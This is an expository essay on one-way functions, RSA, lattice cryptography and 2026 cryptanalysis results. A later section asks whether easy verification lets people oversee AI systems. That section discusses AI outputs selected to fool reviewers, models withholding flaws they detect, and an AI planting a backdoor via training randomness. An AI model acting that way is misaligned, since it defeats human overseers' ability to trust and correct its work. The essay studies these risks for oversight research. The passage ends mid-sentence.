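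The hidden bit leads to pseudorandom generators, which are fast algorithms that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Suppose $f$ is a permutation, so that each $n$-bit string is the output of exactly one $n$-bit input. Then $f(x)$ and $r$ together are $2n$ perfectly random bits, and $b$ is an extra bit that no fast algorithm can predict from them. Taking the hidden bits of $x$, $f(x)$, $f(f(x))$ and so on gives a pseudorandom string of any polynomial length. Two people who share a seed can encrypt a message by adding such a string to it bit by bit, modulo 2.

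Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Conversely, every generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function. If it turns 100 bits into 200, at most one 200-bit string in $2^{100}$ is an output, so anyone who could recover seeds from outputs could tell outputs from random strings. Verifying that a string is an output is easy with its seed but hard without it.

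### Trapdoors and signatures

A trapdoor function is a one-way function that comes with a secret that makes it easy to invert. The RSA system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, takes powers modulo a product of two primes. With $N = 341$, the public function could be

$$f(x) = x^7 \bmod 341,$$

which sends 2 to 128. Somebody who knows that $341 = 11 \times 31$ can compute $(11-1)(31-1) = 300$ and find that $7 \times 43 = 301$. Raising a number to the 301st power modulo 341 gives the number back, so raising 128 to the 43rd power returns 2. Anyone who can factor $N$ can therefore invert $f$. Nobody has proved the converse, so RSA assumes slightly more than that factoring is hard.

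The same secret lets its holder sign messages. To sign the message 5, the holder computes $5^{43} \bmod 341 = 191$, and anyone can check that $191^7$ leaves remainder 5 when divided by 341. The signature is a certificate in the sense of NP. Every message has one, but only the holder of the secret can find it quickly. Real systems first turn the message into a short digest with a hash function. Otherwise a forger could pick the signature 2 and compute the message it fits, $2^7 = 128$.

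A trapdoor based on an NP-complete problem isn't necessarily secure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a system on subset sum. The secret is a list in which each number exceeds the sum of the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 6, 13. Multiplying by 5 modulo 27 disguises it as the public list 10, 15, 3, 11. To encrypt 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and gets 24. The receiver multiplies by 11 modulo 27, which undoes the multiplication by 5, and gets 21. Since 21 = 13 + 6 + 2, the message must be 1011. Shamir broke the basic system in 1982, because subset sum is much easier on disguised lists of this kind than in general.

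Signatures don't need a trapdoor. In Leslie Lamport's scheme, the signer chooses two random strings for each bit of the message and publishes $f$ of both. Revealing the first string signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. A forger would have to invert $f$. Each key can safely sign only one message, but John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build signatures without this limit. Private messages between strangers seem to need more than a one-way function. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that one-way functions are not enough if they are used only as black boxes.

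### One problem that decides whether one-way functions exist

In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a single natural problem is mildly hard on average. The problem is to compute $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the $n$-bit string $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $t$ is a polynomial such as $n^2$. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial $p$, every fast randomized algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, for all sufficiently large $n$.

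The exact length of a string's shortest program is hard to find, but for nearly all 1,000-bit strings, "about 1,000 bits" is a good estimate. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these strings has a program shorter than 990 bits, and none needs one much longer than 1,000 bits.

If $K^t$ is hard in this sense, we can build a weak one-way function from it. The function takes a length $l$ and a string, runs the first $l$ bits of the string as a program for $t(n)$ steps, and outputs $l$ and the program's output. An inverter could find $K^t(x)$ by looking for a program of length 1 that prints $x$, then one of length 2, and so on. The function produces each string with probability at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$ times its probability under the uniform distribution, so an inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs also rarely fails on random strings.

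The proof of the converse uses pseudorandom generators. Their outputs have short programs, consisting of the generator and a seed, so an algorithm for $K^t$ could distinguish them from random strings. But the algorithm may be wrong on a small fraction of strings, which could include every output of an ordinary generator. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by constructing a generator whose outputs are spread almost as widely as random strings.

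### Factoring records and elliptic curves

In practice, cryptography relies on particular functions that people have tried and failed to invert. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports two new records for factoring RSA challenge numbers. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September with Claude. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020.

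The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The best general factoring method, the number field sieve, takes roughly

$$e^{1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

steps. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, which fits Weis's view that many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit number, a common size today, takes about 35 billion times as much. The records therefore show that smaller keys are unsafe without changing the evidence that factoring is hard. A large quantum computer would change the picture entirely, because Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors in polynomial time.

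Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the public key is a fixed point on a curve added to itself $k$ times and the private key is $k$. Repeated doubling makes the public key quick to compute, but the usual attack on an $N$-bit curve takes about $2^{N/2}$ steps, or $2^{128}$ for a 256-bit curve. After the refutation of ETH, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential classical algorithm for finding $k$. kjfriedo describes it in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

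There may be a more serious, unpublished attack. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Its announcement refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in current use (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

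Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the NSA lists that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the same larger curve and RSA keys. John D. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, repeats speculation that an attack now takes $2^{N/3}$ steps. For a 256-bit curve, that would be about $2^{85}$ steps, roughly nine trillion times fewer than before. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

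### Ajtai's link between the worst case and the average

The main post-quantum systems use lattices. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of its basis vectors. The vectors (201, 37) and (1648, 297) generate the same lattice as (1, 32) and (40, 1), but the second basis makes the lattice's short vectors obvious. The shortest vector is easy to find in two dimensions, but the known methods for finding it take time exponential in the number of dimensions.

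In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that random instances of one lattice problem are as hard as the worst case of another. The first problem is to take a random matrix $A$ of numbers modulo $q$, with $n$ rows and many more columns, and find a nonzero vector $z$ of small whole numbers such that $Az$ is 0 modulo $q$. If a fast algorithm can do this for a noticeable fraction of matrices, then another fast algorithm can find short vectors in every $n$-dimensional lattice, at most a polynomial factor longer than the shortest possible.

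The second algorithm starts with $n$ linearly independent, long vectors of the given lattice. These vectors form the edges of a slanted box, and dividing each edge into $q$ parts cuts the box into $q^n$ cells. The algorithm then picks random lattice points spread over the box and records each point's cell as $n$ numbers modulo $q$. Each point's numbers form one column of a nearly random matrix $A$, and the first algorithm finds a suitable $z$.

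The algorithm then adds up the lattice points, using the entries of $z$ as coefficients. The same combination of the cells' corners is also a lattice vector, because $Az$ is a multiple of $q$. Subtracting it from the sum leaves a lattice vector that combines only the points' small offsets within their cells. If $q$ is large enough, this vector is shorter than the longest edge of the box, so it can help form a smaller box. The algorithm repeats this until the cells are too small for random lattice points to spread evenly over them.

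No similar theorem is known for factoring, where some ways of choosing the primes might be easy to attack. But Ajtai's theorem doesn't show that P ≠ NP is enough for cryptography, because finding vectors that are only this short is probably not NP-hard.

Oded Regev proved a similar result in 2005 for learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from slightly wrong equations. If the secret is (3, 5) and we work modulo 17, the expression $4s_1 + 7s_2$ equals 13, but the published value might be 14. Gaussian elimination would find the secret quickly if the equations were exact, but when they contain errors, it combines those errors until they obscure the answer.

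### The lattice results of November 2026

LWE needs large matrices, so practical systems give them a pattern. In one common version, each row shifts the previous one by one place and flips the sign of the number that wraps around. The row 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes −2, 3, 1, 4, and a single row determines the whole block. Module-LWE uses a $k$-by-$k$ arrangement of such blocks, where $k$ is the rank. According to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), this makes keys about ten times smaller and preserves the link to worst-case hardness. But that link is now to problems on module lattices, which have the same kind of pattern, so an algorithm that exploited it to solve those problems would make the guarantee worthless.

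Before November, Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, had used symmetries of the pattern to attack some Module-LWE instances more efficiently than comparable unstructured ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack exploits a symmetry of HAWK's lattice and, as CyberScoop reported, halves the effective key strength.

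On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some module-lattice problems, including versions of Module-LWE. For blocks of size $n$ and rank $k$, where $n$ is a power of two, it takes about

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

steps. For any fixed rank this is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is quasi-polynomial, where researchers had expected exponential time.

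The result concerns the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures. At the sizes these standards use, the new algorithm is far worse than older attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. That version should be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key.

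The standards also keep $n$ fixed at 256 and gain security by raising the rank $k$, while the speed-up appears as $n$ grows. With $n = 256$, the expression $n^{\log_2 n}$ is only $2^{64}$, so nearly all of the running time comes from the constants and the dependence on rank, which is also where an improvement would matter most. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He later added, in a passage that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

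CIRG expects better versions of the attack but doesn't know whether they will threaten real systems. It advises continuing the move to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends using the highest practical security level and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells people who already use the standards to do nothing for now.

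The ETH refutation led to separate attacks that need no quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) attacks a version of LWE with one patterned block and a secret made of 0s and 1s. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The paper expresses the equations as a network of tables whose size is proportional to $n$ when the errors stay within a fixed range. The method behind the refutation then takes $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. As with 3-SAT, the attack is faster than older methods only at astronomical problem sizes.

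### Unstructured lattices

Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on them are secure. Other papers in the same release strengthen the theory behind these systems. Failed attacks once supported ETH in the same way, but here capable AI models had looked for an attack and found one only on structured lattices.

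Progress on unstructured lattices has been more limited. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.7314n+o(n)}$ Time* (Gao, Feng and Hu, 2026) improved a proven bound of $2^n$, and *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in $2^{n/2+o(n)}$ Time* (Hhan, 2026) soon lowered it again. Both algorithms still take exponential time. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves a running time of $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ for some kinds of LWE with a small error relative to the modulus. This is subexponential, but $\ln\ln n$ grows so slowly that it is still below 2 at $n = 1000$.

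In August 2026, Simon claimed a quantum algorithm that would have broken LWE, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). Three researchers soon proved that the algorithm couldn't work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a related problem, but it needs quasi-polynomially many quantum samples, and the known reductions from LWE provide only polynomially many.

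### Which assumptions have held

All of these systems rest on assumptions that can weaken without warning, and by different amounts:

| Assumption | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | No better general algorithm; new records up to 896 bits; false for a large quantum computer |
| Elliptic-curve keys are hard to recover | Subexponential attack in theory; reports of an undisclosed weakness; false for a large quantum computer |
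| Module lattices are hard | Quasi-polynomial quantum attack at fixed rank; no practical attack on the standards |
| Unstructured lattices are hard | Holds for mainstream systems; subexponential attack on some versions of LWE |
| The AES cipher and the SHA-2 hash functions are secure | No practical attack on the full versions |

A system can also fail while the assumption it rests on holds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to attack published constructions and broke eight, each through a flaw in what was built on the underlying assumption. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single message, but this one could be opened to any message.

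In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) recommends hash functions as an alternative to lattices because they have less pattern for AI to exploit. Ben-Sasson runs a company that builds on hash functions, but there is also a theoretical argument for hash-based signatures. They need little more than a one-way function, and no signature scheme would be secure if one-way functions didn't exist.

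## The argument from NP to checking AI outputs, and its counterexamples

Researchers who want people to stay in control of AI systems often start by observing that judging work is easier than doing it. If this holds widely enough, people can supervise systems that are better at the work than they are. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, lists this observation among five reasons for hope in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and Leike's plan is for AI systems to do most of this research while people evaluate the results.

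Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calling verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes how people might supervise work they can't judge alone. They first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate reliably, such as reporting bugs that people can then confirm. The assistant helps them evaluate harder work, such as a whole code base, and they train a better assistant on that, and so on. Research at the second level has no flaw that people could confirm if somebody pointed it out. An audience member compared the levels to the polynomial hierarchy, and the comparison fits, since "no flaw"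 is a "for all" condition. For Leike, a core difficulty is knowing which level a task is on, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

### Everyday evidence and the appeal to NP

P ≠ NP is only one piece of Leike's evidence. He writes that it would make the principle formally true for a large class of problems, and that the principle also holds in practice for SAT solving and proof search. His other evidence comes from everyday life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies can assess employees' work in much less time than it takes to do. These observations don't depend on whether P equals NP. Most of Christiano's examples are also everyday ones, such as recognizing a good computer science paper or testing whether a new graphics processor works.

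Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of decisions. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means the second committee would reject nearly half of the papers the first one accepts. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee is right.

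Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Most buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims, because testing it takes expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products are often widespread.

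### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that the appeal to NP is nearly circular. NP contains only problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, but we can't infer from it whether the results of the tasks we want to give AI systems are easy to check.

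A popular illustration of P versus NP has the same gap. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao (2010) presents a version in which a fast circuit decides whether a piece of music is pleasing, and composing means finding an input that the circuit accepts. If P equalled NP, a computer could find one quickly. The illustration assumes that someone already has the circuit.

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, for instance one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

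Wentworth's example compares different tasks from those in the definition of NP. In that definition, the finder looks for a certificate $w$ for an instance $x$, and the checker checks $w$ against the same $x$. In Wentworth's example, the producer chooses $x$, while the checker must handle every possible $x$ and gets no certificate. The programs that are easiest to write are also easy to check, since a program with no loops or recursion always halts. So the example doesn't show that any particular program is easier to write than to check. But supervising an AI system does resemble the example in one respect, because the system chooses what to submit and the overseer must handle whatever it submits.

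### Easy to make, hard to recognize

Semiprimes, the products of two primes, are a clearer example. To make one with about 1,000 digits, we can multiply two 500-digit primes. Testing whether a number is prime seems much easier than factoring it, as MathWorld's *RSA Number* notes. But nobody knows a fast general way to tell whether a composite number has exactly two prime factors without factoring it.

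It is sometimes possible to show that a small number is a semiprime without finding its factors. *New Formulas for Semi-Primes* (2016) uses the fact that three primes larger than the cube root of $N$ would multiply to more than $N$, so a composite number with no prime factor up to its cube root has exactly two prime factors. The remainder test used earlier shows that 341 is composite. Its cube root is just under 7, and none of 2, 3 and 5 divides it, so 341 is a semiprime. This argument doesn't use the factors, 11 and 31. For a 1,000-digit number, however, the cube root has 334 digits, and trying every prime up to it is infeasible.

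Seurin, in *On the Lossiness of the Rabin Trapdoor Function*, considers two kinds of semiprime $N = pq$. In the first, both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, as in $21 = 3 \times 7$. In the second, both leave remainder 1, as in $65 = 5 \times 13$. The two kinds differ when the numbers that are squares modulo $N$ and share no factor with it are squared again. Modulo 21, these numbers are 1, 4 and 16, and their squares, 1, 16 and 4, are all different. Modulo 65, they include 1, 14, 51 and 64, which all have the square 1. Whoever chose the primes knows which kind of $N$ it is, but Seurin's security proof assumes that nobody else can tell the two kinds apart efficiently.

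The output of a pseudorandom generator is also easy to make and, by design, hard to recognize without the seed.

In learning theory, either generating or evaluating can be the harder task. In 1994 Michael Kearns and colleagues compared two ways of learning a probability distribution from samples. A generator produces new samples, and an evaluator computes how probable a given sample is. They found a case in which an algorithm can efficiently learn a generator but not an evaluator. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, found a class of distributions for which an algorithm can efficiently learn an evaluator but not a generator.

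Xiao's main theorem is closer to Leike's principle. Learning to appreciate means predicting which pieces a listener will like after seeing pieces labelled with that listener's opinions. Learning to create means producing new pieces in a composer's style after hearing old ones. If no fast algorithm can learn to appreciate in general, none can learn to create in general either. Here "in general" means coping with everything that circuits of a certain size can compute. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the implication fails for some narrower classes, where learning to create is easy and learning to appreciate is hard.

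### Perfect play

In all these cases except halting, a short certificate exists, even if the checker doesn't have it. For perfect play in games, one probably doesn't exist. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win in chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board takes exponential time. The obvious proof that White can force a win has to answer every possible reply by Black at every turn, not just the replies in one winning game. If Black has 30 legal moves at each turn and the win takes 20 moves, that makes about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ lines of play. If every winning position had a short certificate, NP would contain every problem solvable in exponential time, which few theorists believe.

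In his talk, Leike calls chess easy to evaluate because anybody can see who won. Knowing who won is enough to train a strong player, but it doesn't show that the player's moves are the best possible. Leike mentions elsewhere that superhuman Go programs have simple exploits.

### Four replies

Christiano replied to Wentworth that an overseer can reject any output that isn't clearly correct. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and the result is 6.0000001 inches, the overseer can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. Likewise, the overseer can ask for a different program if the one delivered searches the axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction and halts only if it finds one.

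In effect, the overseer replaces the set of all halting programs with a smaller set that is easy to recognize, such as programs in which the number of times each loop runs is set before it starts. The overseer will reject some good answers, but Leike argues in the comments on his post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that accepting bad ones is a much bigger problem, since extra computing power can make up for the good answers lost. If an overseer passes one good answer in 1,000 and no bad ones, a system that produces several thousand good answers will still get a few through.

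This doesn't help with a 1,000-digit semiprime, because no number that long is plainly a semiprime. The overseer can instead ask the producer for a certificate, such as the two factors of a semiprime or the seed of a pseudorandom string. Whenever a fast program makes an object from random bits, those bits certify that the object came from that program, because a checker can run the program again with the same bits. But they certify only where the object came from. Rerunning an AI system with the same random bits can confirm that the system wrote a certain plan, but not that the plan is safe.

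Another commenter defended the appeal to NP itself by pointing out that one problem can have many proof systems. If an algorithm solves the problem, a checker can ignore the proof and run that algorithm, as with the problems in P. So checking is never harder than finding if we can choose any valid proof system. The halting problem doesn't contradict this, because no algorithm solves it.

The argument is correct, but it is of little use to a weak overseer. If an AI system needs a million hours of computing to solve a problem, the argument guarantees only a check that takes about as long. That check also repeats the system's method, including any mistakes in it.

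The most useful reply in practice concerns flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program can be extremely hard, but Christiano observes that confirming one is usually easy once it has been pointed out. An input that triggers the hole is a certificate. If the overseer can't follow the explanation, whoever found the hole can demonstrate it by attacking the system. Christiano looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found them fairly easy for lay people to recognize once the trick was explained.

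There is some experimental evidence too. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by an AI model. He adds that the task wasn't hard for people to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about work they can't judge unaided.

### Answers chosen to pass

Wentworth had already raised a different objection in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose $2^{200}$ texts of 10,000 bits look like promising alignment proposals, and $2^{100}$ of those would work. A promising text chosen at random then works with probability $2^{-100}$, and selecting harder for texts that look promising doesn't improve the odds.

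Christiano answered that the same count would also be an argument against trusting human researchers, who write texts that look good to their colleagues too and don't choose those texts at random. He thinks fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. If the review is long and includes well-informed critics, he expects good work to become the easier way to pass. Wentworth replied that people judging their own writing can draw on the reasoning behind it as well as the finished text. An AI system's reasoning may be so unlike ours that faking a readable account of it is easier than following one. Complexity theory can't settle this disagreement, which is about how particular reviewers and AI systems behave.

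The difficulty never arises in NP because an NP verifier rejects every certificate for a false claim, even one chosen to deceive it, so any answer it accepts is correct. A checker with even a small error rate can pass mostly bad answers when good ones are rare. Suppose it wrongly passes one bad answer in a million, and one answer in a billion is good. A system that tries a billion answers and submits whatever passes will submit about 1,000 bad answers for each good one.

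### "There is no flaw"

An overseer who can confirm each reported flaw still can't tell from those checks whether any flaws remain. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out an error. Others could then confirm the error, but before that they had no reported flaw to check. Similarly, when an AI system reports bugs in code, we make progress by fixing each one. When the reports stop, either the code is sound or the system has missed something. The claim that the code has no flaws is about all cases, like claims in coNP, and may have no short proof.

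Leike acknowledges that deliberately hidden flaws are hard to find. He describes an AI system that writes training code and plants a backdoor in the trained model by controlling only the randomness the code uses. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. If the code might be dangerous to run, the reviewer can't safely test it either, and Leike suggests that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. He refers to Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to other questions about what programs do. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program computes what we want.

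### Five premises

For NP to support the claim about AI outputs, somebody must first specify exactly what counts as a correct answer. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) argues that most real problems are outside NP. For example, he wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values, but has no idea how to write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given fridge is the best. Another commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem at all, so it can't be a hard one. If Wentworth could write down a fast function that scored fridges, he could score each one and pick the best, which would put the problem in P. The correction is right, and it makes NP even less relevant to such choices.

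Software can have the same problem. Formal verification can in principle show that a large piece of code from a contractor does what the customer wants, but Wentworth says that stating precisely what the customer wants takes at least as much work as writing the code.

The second premise is that correct answers have short certificates. A halting program has a certificate, the record of its run, but no algorithm can compute in advance how long that record might be.

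The third is that the producer can find the certificate and supplies it. Someone who makes a semiprime knows its factors but may have good reason to withhold them, since the factors of an RSA number reveal the private key. Someone who received the number from elsewhere may be unable to find them. A model critiquing its own answer might notice flaws and not mention them. The discriminator-critique gap is Leike's term for the difference between the flaws a model can detect and those it points out. The gap was surprisingly small in his team's tests, but it didn't shrink as models got larger.

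Fourth, the checker has to be correct and fast enough at the sizes people deal with. A commenter on Wentworth's post defended Christiano by separating "verification is easier than generation" from "verification is easy". Hidden faults in a fridge don't refute the first claim unless building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. This is a fair defence of the first claim, but an overseer has limited time. If the work takes a million hours and checking it takes a hundredth of that, an overseer with 1,000 hours still can't check it.

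The fifth premise is that the check is sound even against answers chosen to pass it. Leike proposes a way to measure this for human reviewers. The experimenter plants a known flaw in a copy of a real answer, then shows each reviewer either the original or the copy at random, with or without help from an AI assistant. This measures how often reviewers find the flaw and how much the assistant helps. An audience member objected that reviewers might detect traces of the editing instead of the flaw. The test also covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant.

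| Case | Premises that fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an arbitrary program halts | Short certificate |
| A large semiprime or pseudorandom string on its own | Certificate supplied |
| Perfect play in generalized chess | Short certificate, as far as anyone knows |
| The best fridge for a particular person | Exact specification |
| A supplement whose label may be false | Affordable checker |
| Code with no security holes | Often exact specification; short certificate not guaranteed |
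| Alignment proposals selected for approval | Exact specification; soundness |

The last row is the work Leike most wants to delegate. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he doubts that people without AI assistance could reject every bad proposal. He is more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also argues that if evaluation weren't easier, researchers who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. One commenter fears the opposite, because people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws.

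Wentworth needs only one exception to make his case. If a system's safety requires a property that we can't verify, such as not deceiving us strategically, verifying everything else about it is not enough. Delegation may still work for research that doesn't depend on such a property. The later *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

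## Interactive and probabilistic proofs

A claim without a short certificate may still be checkable if the verifier can toss coins and ask questions. Coin tosses alone help with checking the product of two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$. The school method multiplies every row of $A$ by every column of $B$, which takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way to check a claim that $AB = C$. The verifier picks a column $r$ of $n$ random 0s and 1s, computes $Br$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Each of these products involves a matrix and a single column, so the test takes about $n^2$ steps.

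A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in some column $k$. If every other bit of $r$ is fixed, changing the $k$th bit from 0 to 1 changes the entry of $Dr$ in the same row as $d$ by $d$, so at most one of the two bit values can make that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that reaches this limit. $A$ and $B$ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the proposed $C$ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), so $D$ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Multiplying $D$ by the column (0, 0) or (1, 1) gives zero and misses the error, while multiplying it by (1, 0) or (0, 1) reveals the error.

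Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. This holds for every wrong $C$, including one chosen to deceive, as long as the verifier picks $r$ after receiving $C$. A human reviewer who overlooks a flaw may well overlook it again, but each new $r$ gives an independent chance of finding it. If an AI system submitted a million wrong products, one might pass 20 rounds, but the chance that any would pass 60 rounds is below one in a trillion.

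*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a version that needs only one random number $r$. It works modulo a prime $p$ and uses the column $r, r^2, \ldots, r^n$. Each row of $D$ then gives a polynomial in $r$ of degree at most $n$, which has at most $n$ zeros unless all its coefficients are zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most $n/p$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 2^{61} - 1$, this probability is less than one in 200 trillion after one round.

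### Multiplying and checking matrices

When Freivalds published his test, the fastest known matrix multiplication method was Volker Strassen's, which takes $O(n^{2.81})$ steps (*Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, 2016). Decades of refinements lowered the exponent to 2.371177, and in October 2026 OpenAI showed that any exponent above 9/4 is achievable. OpenAI's argument didn't construct the algorithms, but Pass (2026) gives an explicit one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and warns that its constants are enormous.

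Then on 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

| Task for $n = 10{,}000$ | Multiplications, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by the school method | $10^{12}$ |
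| Multiplying with exponent 2.81 (1969) | $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Multiplying with exponent 2.371 (early 2026) | $3 \times 10^9$ |
| Multiplying with exponent 9/4 (October 2026) | $10^9$ |
| Checking with one random number | $3 \times 10^8$ |

Finding the product is thus provably harder than checking it, at least for methods that work by arithmetic on the entries. The proven gap is small at practical sizes. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's paper shows that multiplying takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For $n = 10{,}000$ that is 500 million, less than twice what the check takes, and the ratio grows only as $n^{1/4}$.

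The gap also depends on randomness. Chen proves that a checker that uses exact arithmetic on real numbers and never makes a mistake needs essentially as many steps as matrix multiplication. Whenever such a checker accepts, the equalities it has tested determine the product. Chen follows how the product changes as $A$ and $B$ vary, and from this derives a way to approximate any matrix product as closely as we like, using at most 30 multiplications for each step of the checker. A fast checker would therefore give a fast multiplication method.

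Künnemann's *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) notes that refined versions of Freivalds' test need only about $\log_2 n$ random bits, plus a constant. Trying every setting of those bits would remove the chance of error, but it would take on the order of $n$ rounds and so $n^3$ steps. Deterministic methods are faster in some special cases. For example, if $C$ has at most one wrong entry, an algorithm in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* finds and corrects it in $O(n^2)$ steps.

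### Questions the prover can't predict

In Freivalds' test, the prover only hands over $C$. In an interactive proof, the verifier can also ask questions and choose each one in light of the earlier answers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar model. A problem $L$ has an interactive proof if there is a randomized polynomial-time verifier $V$ with two properties:

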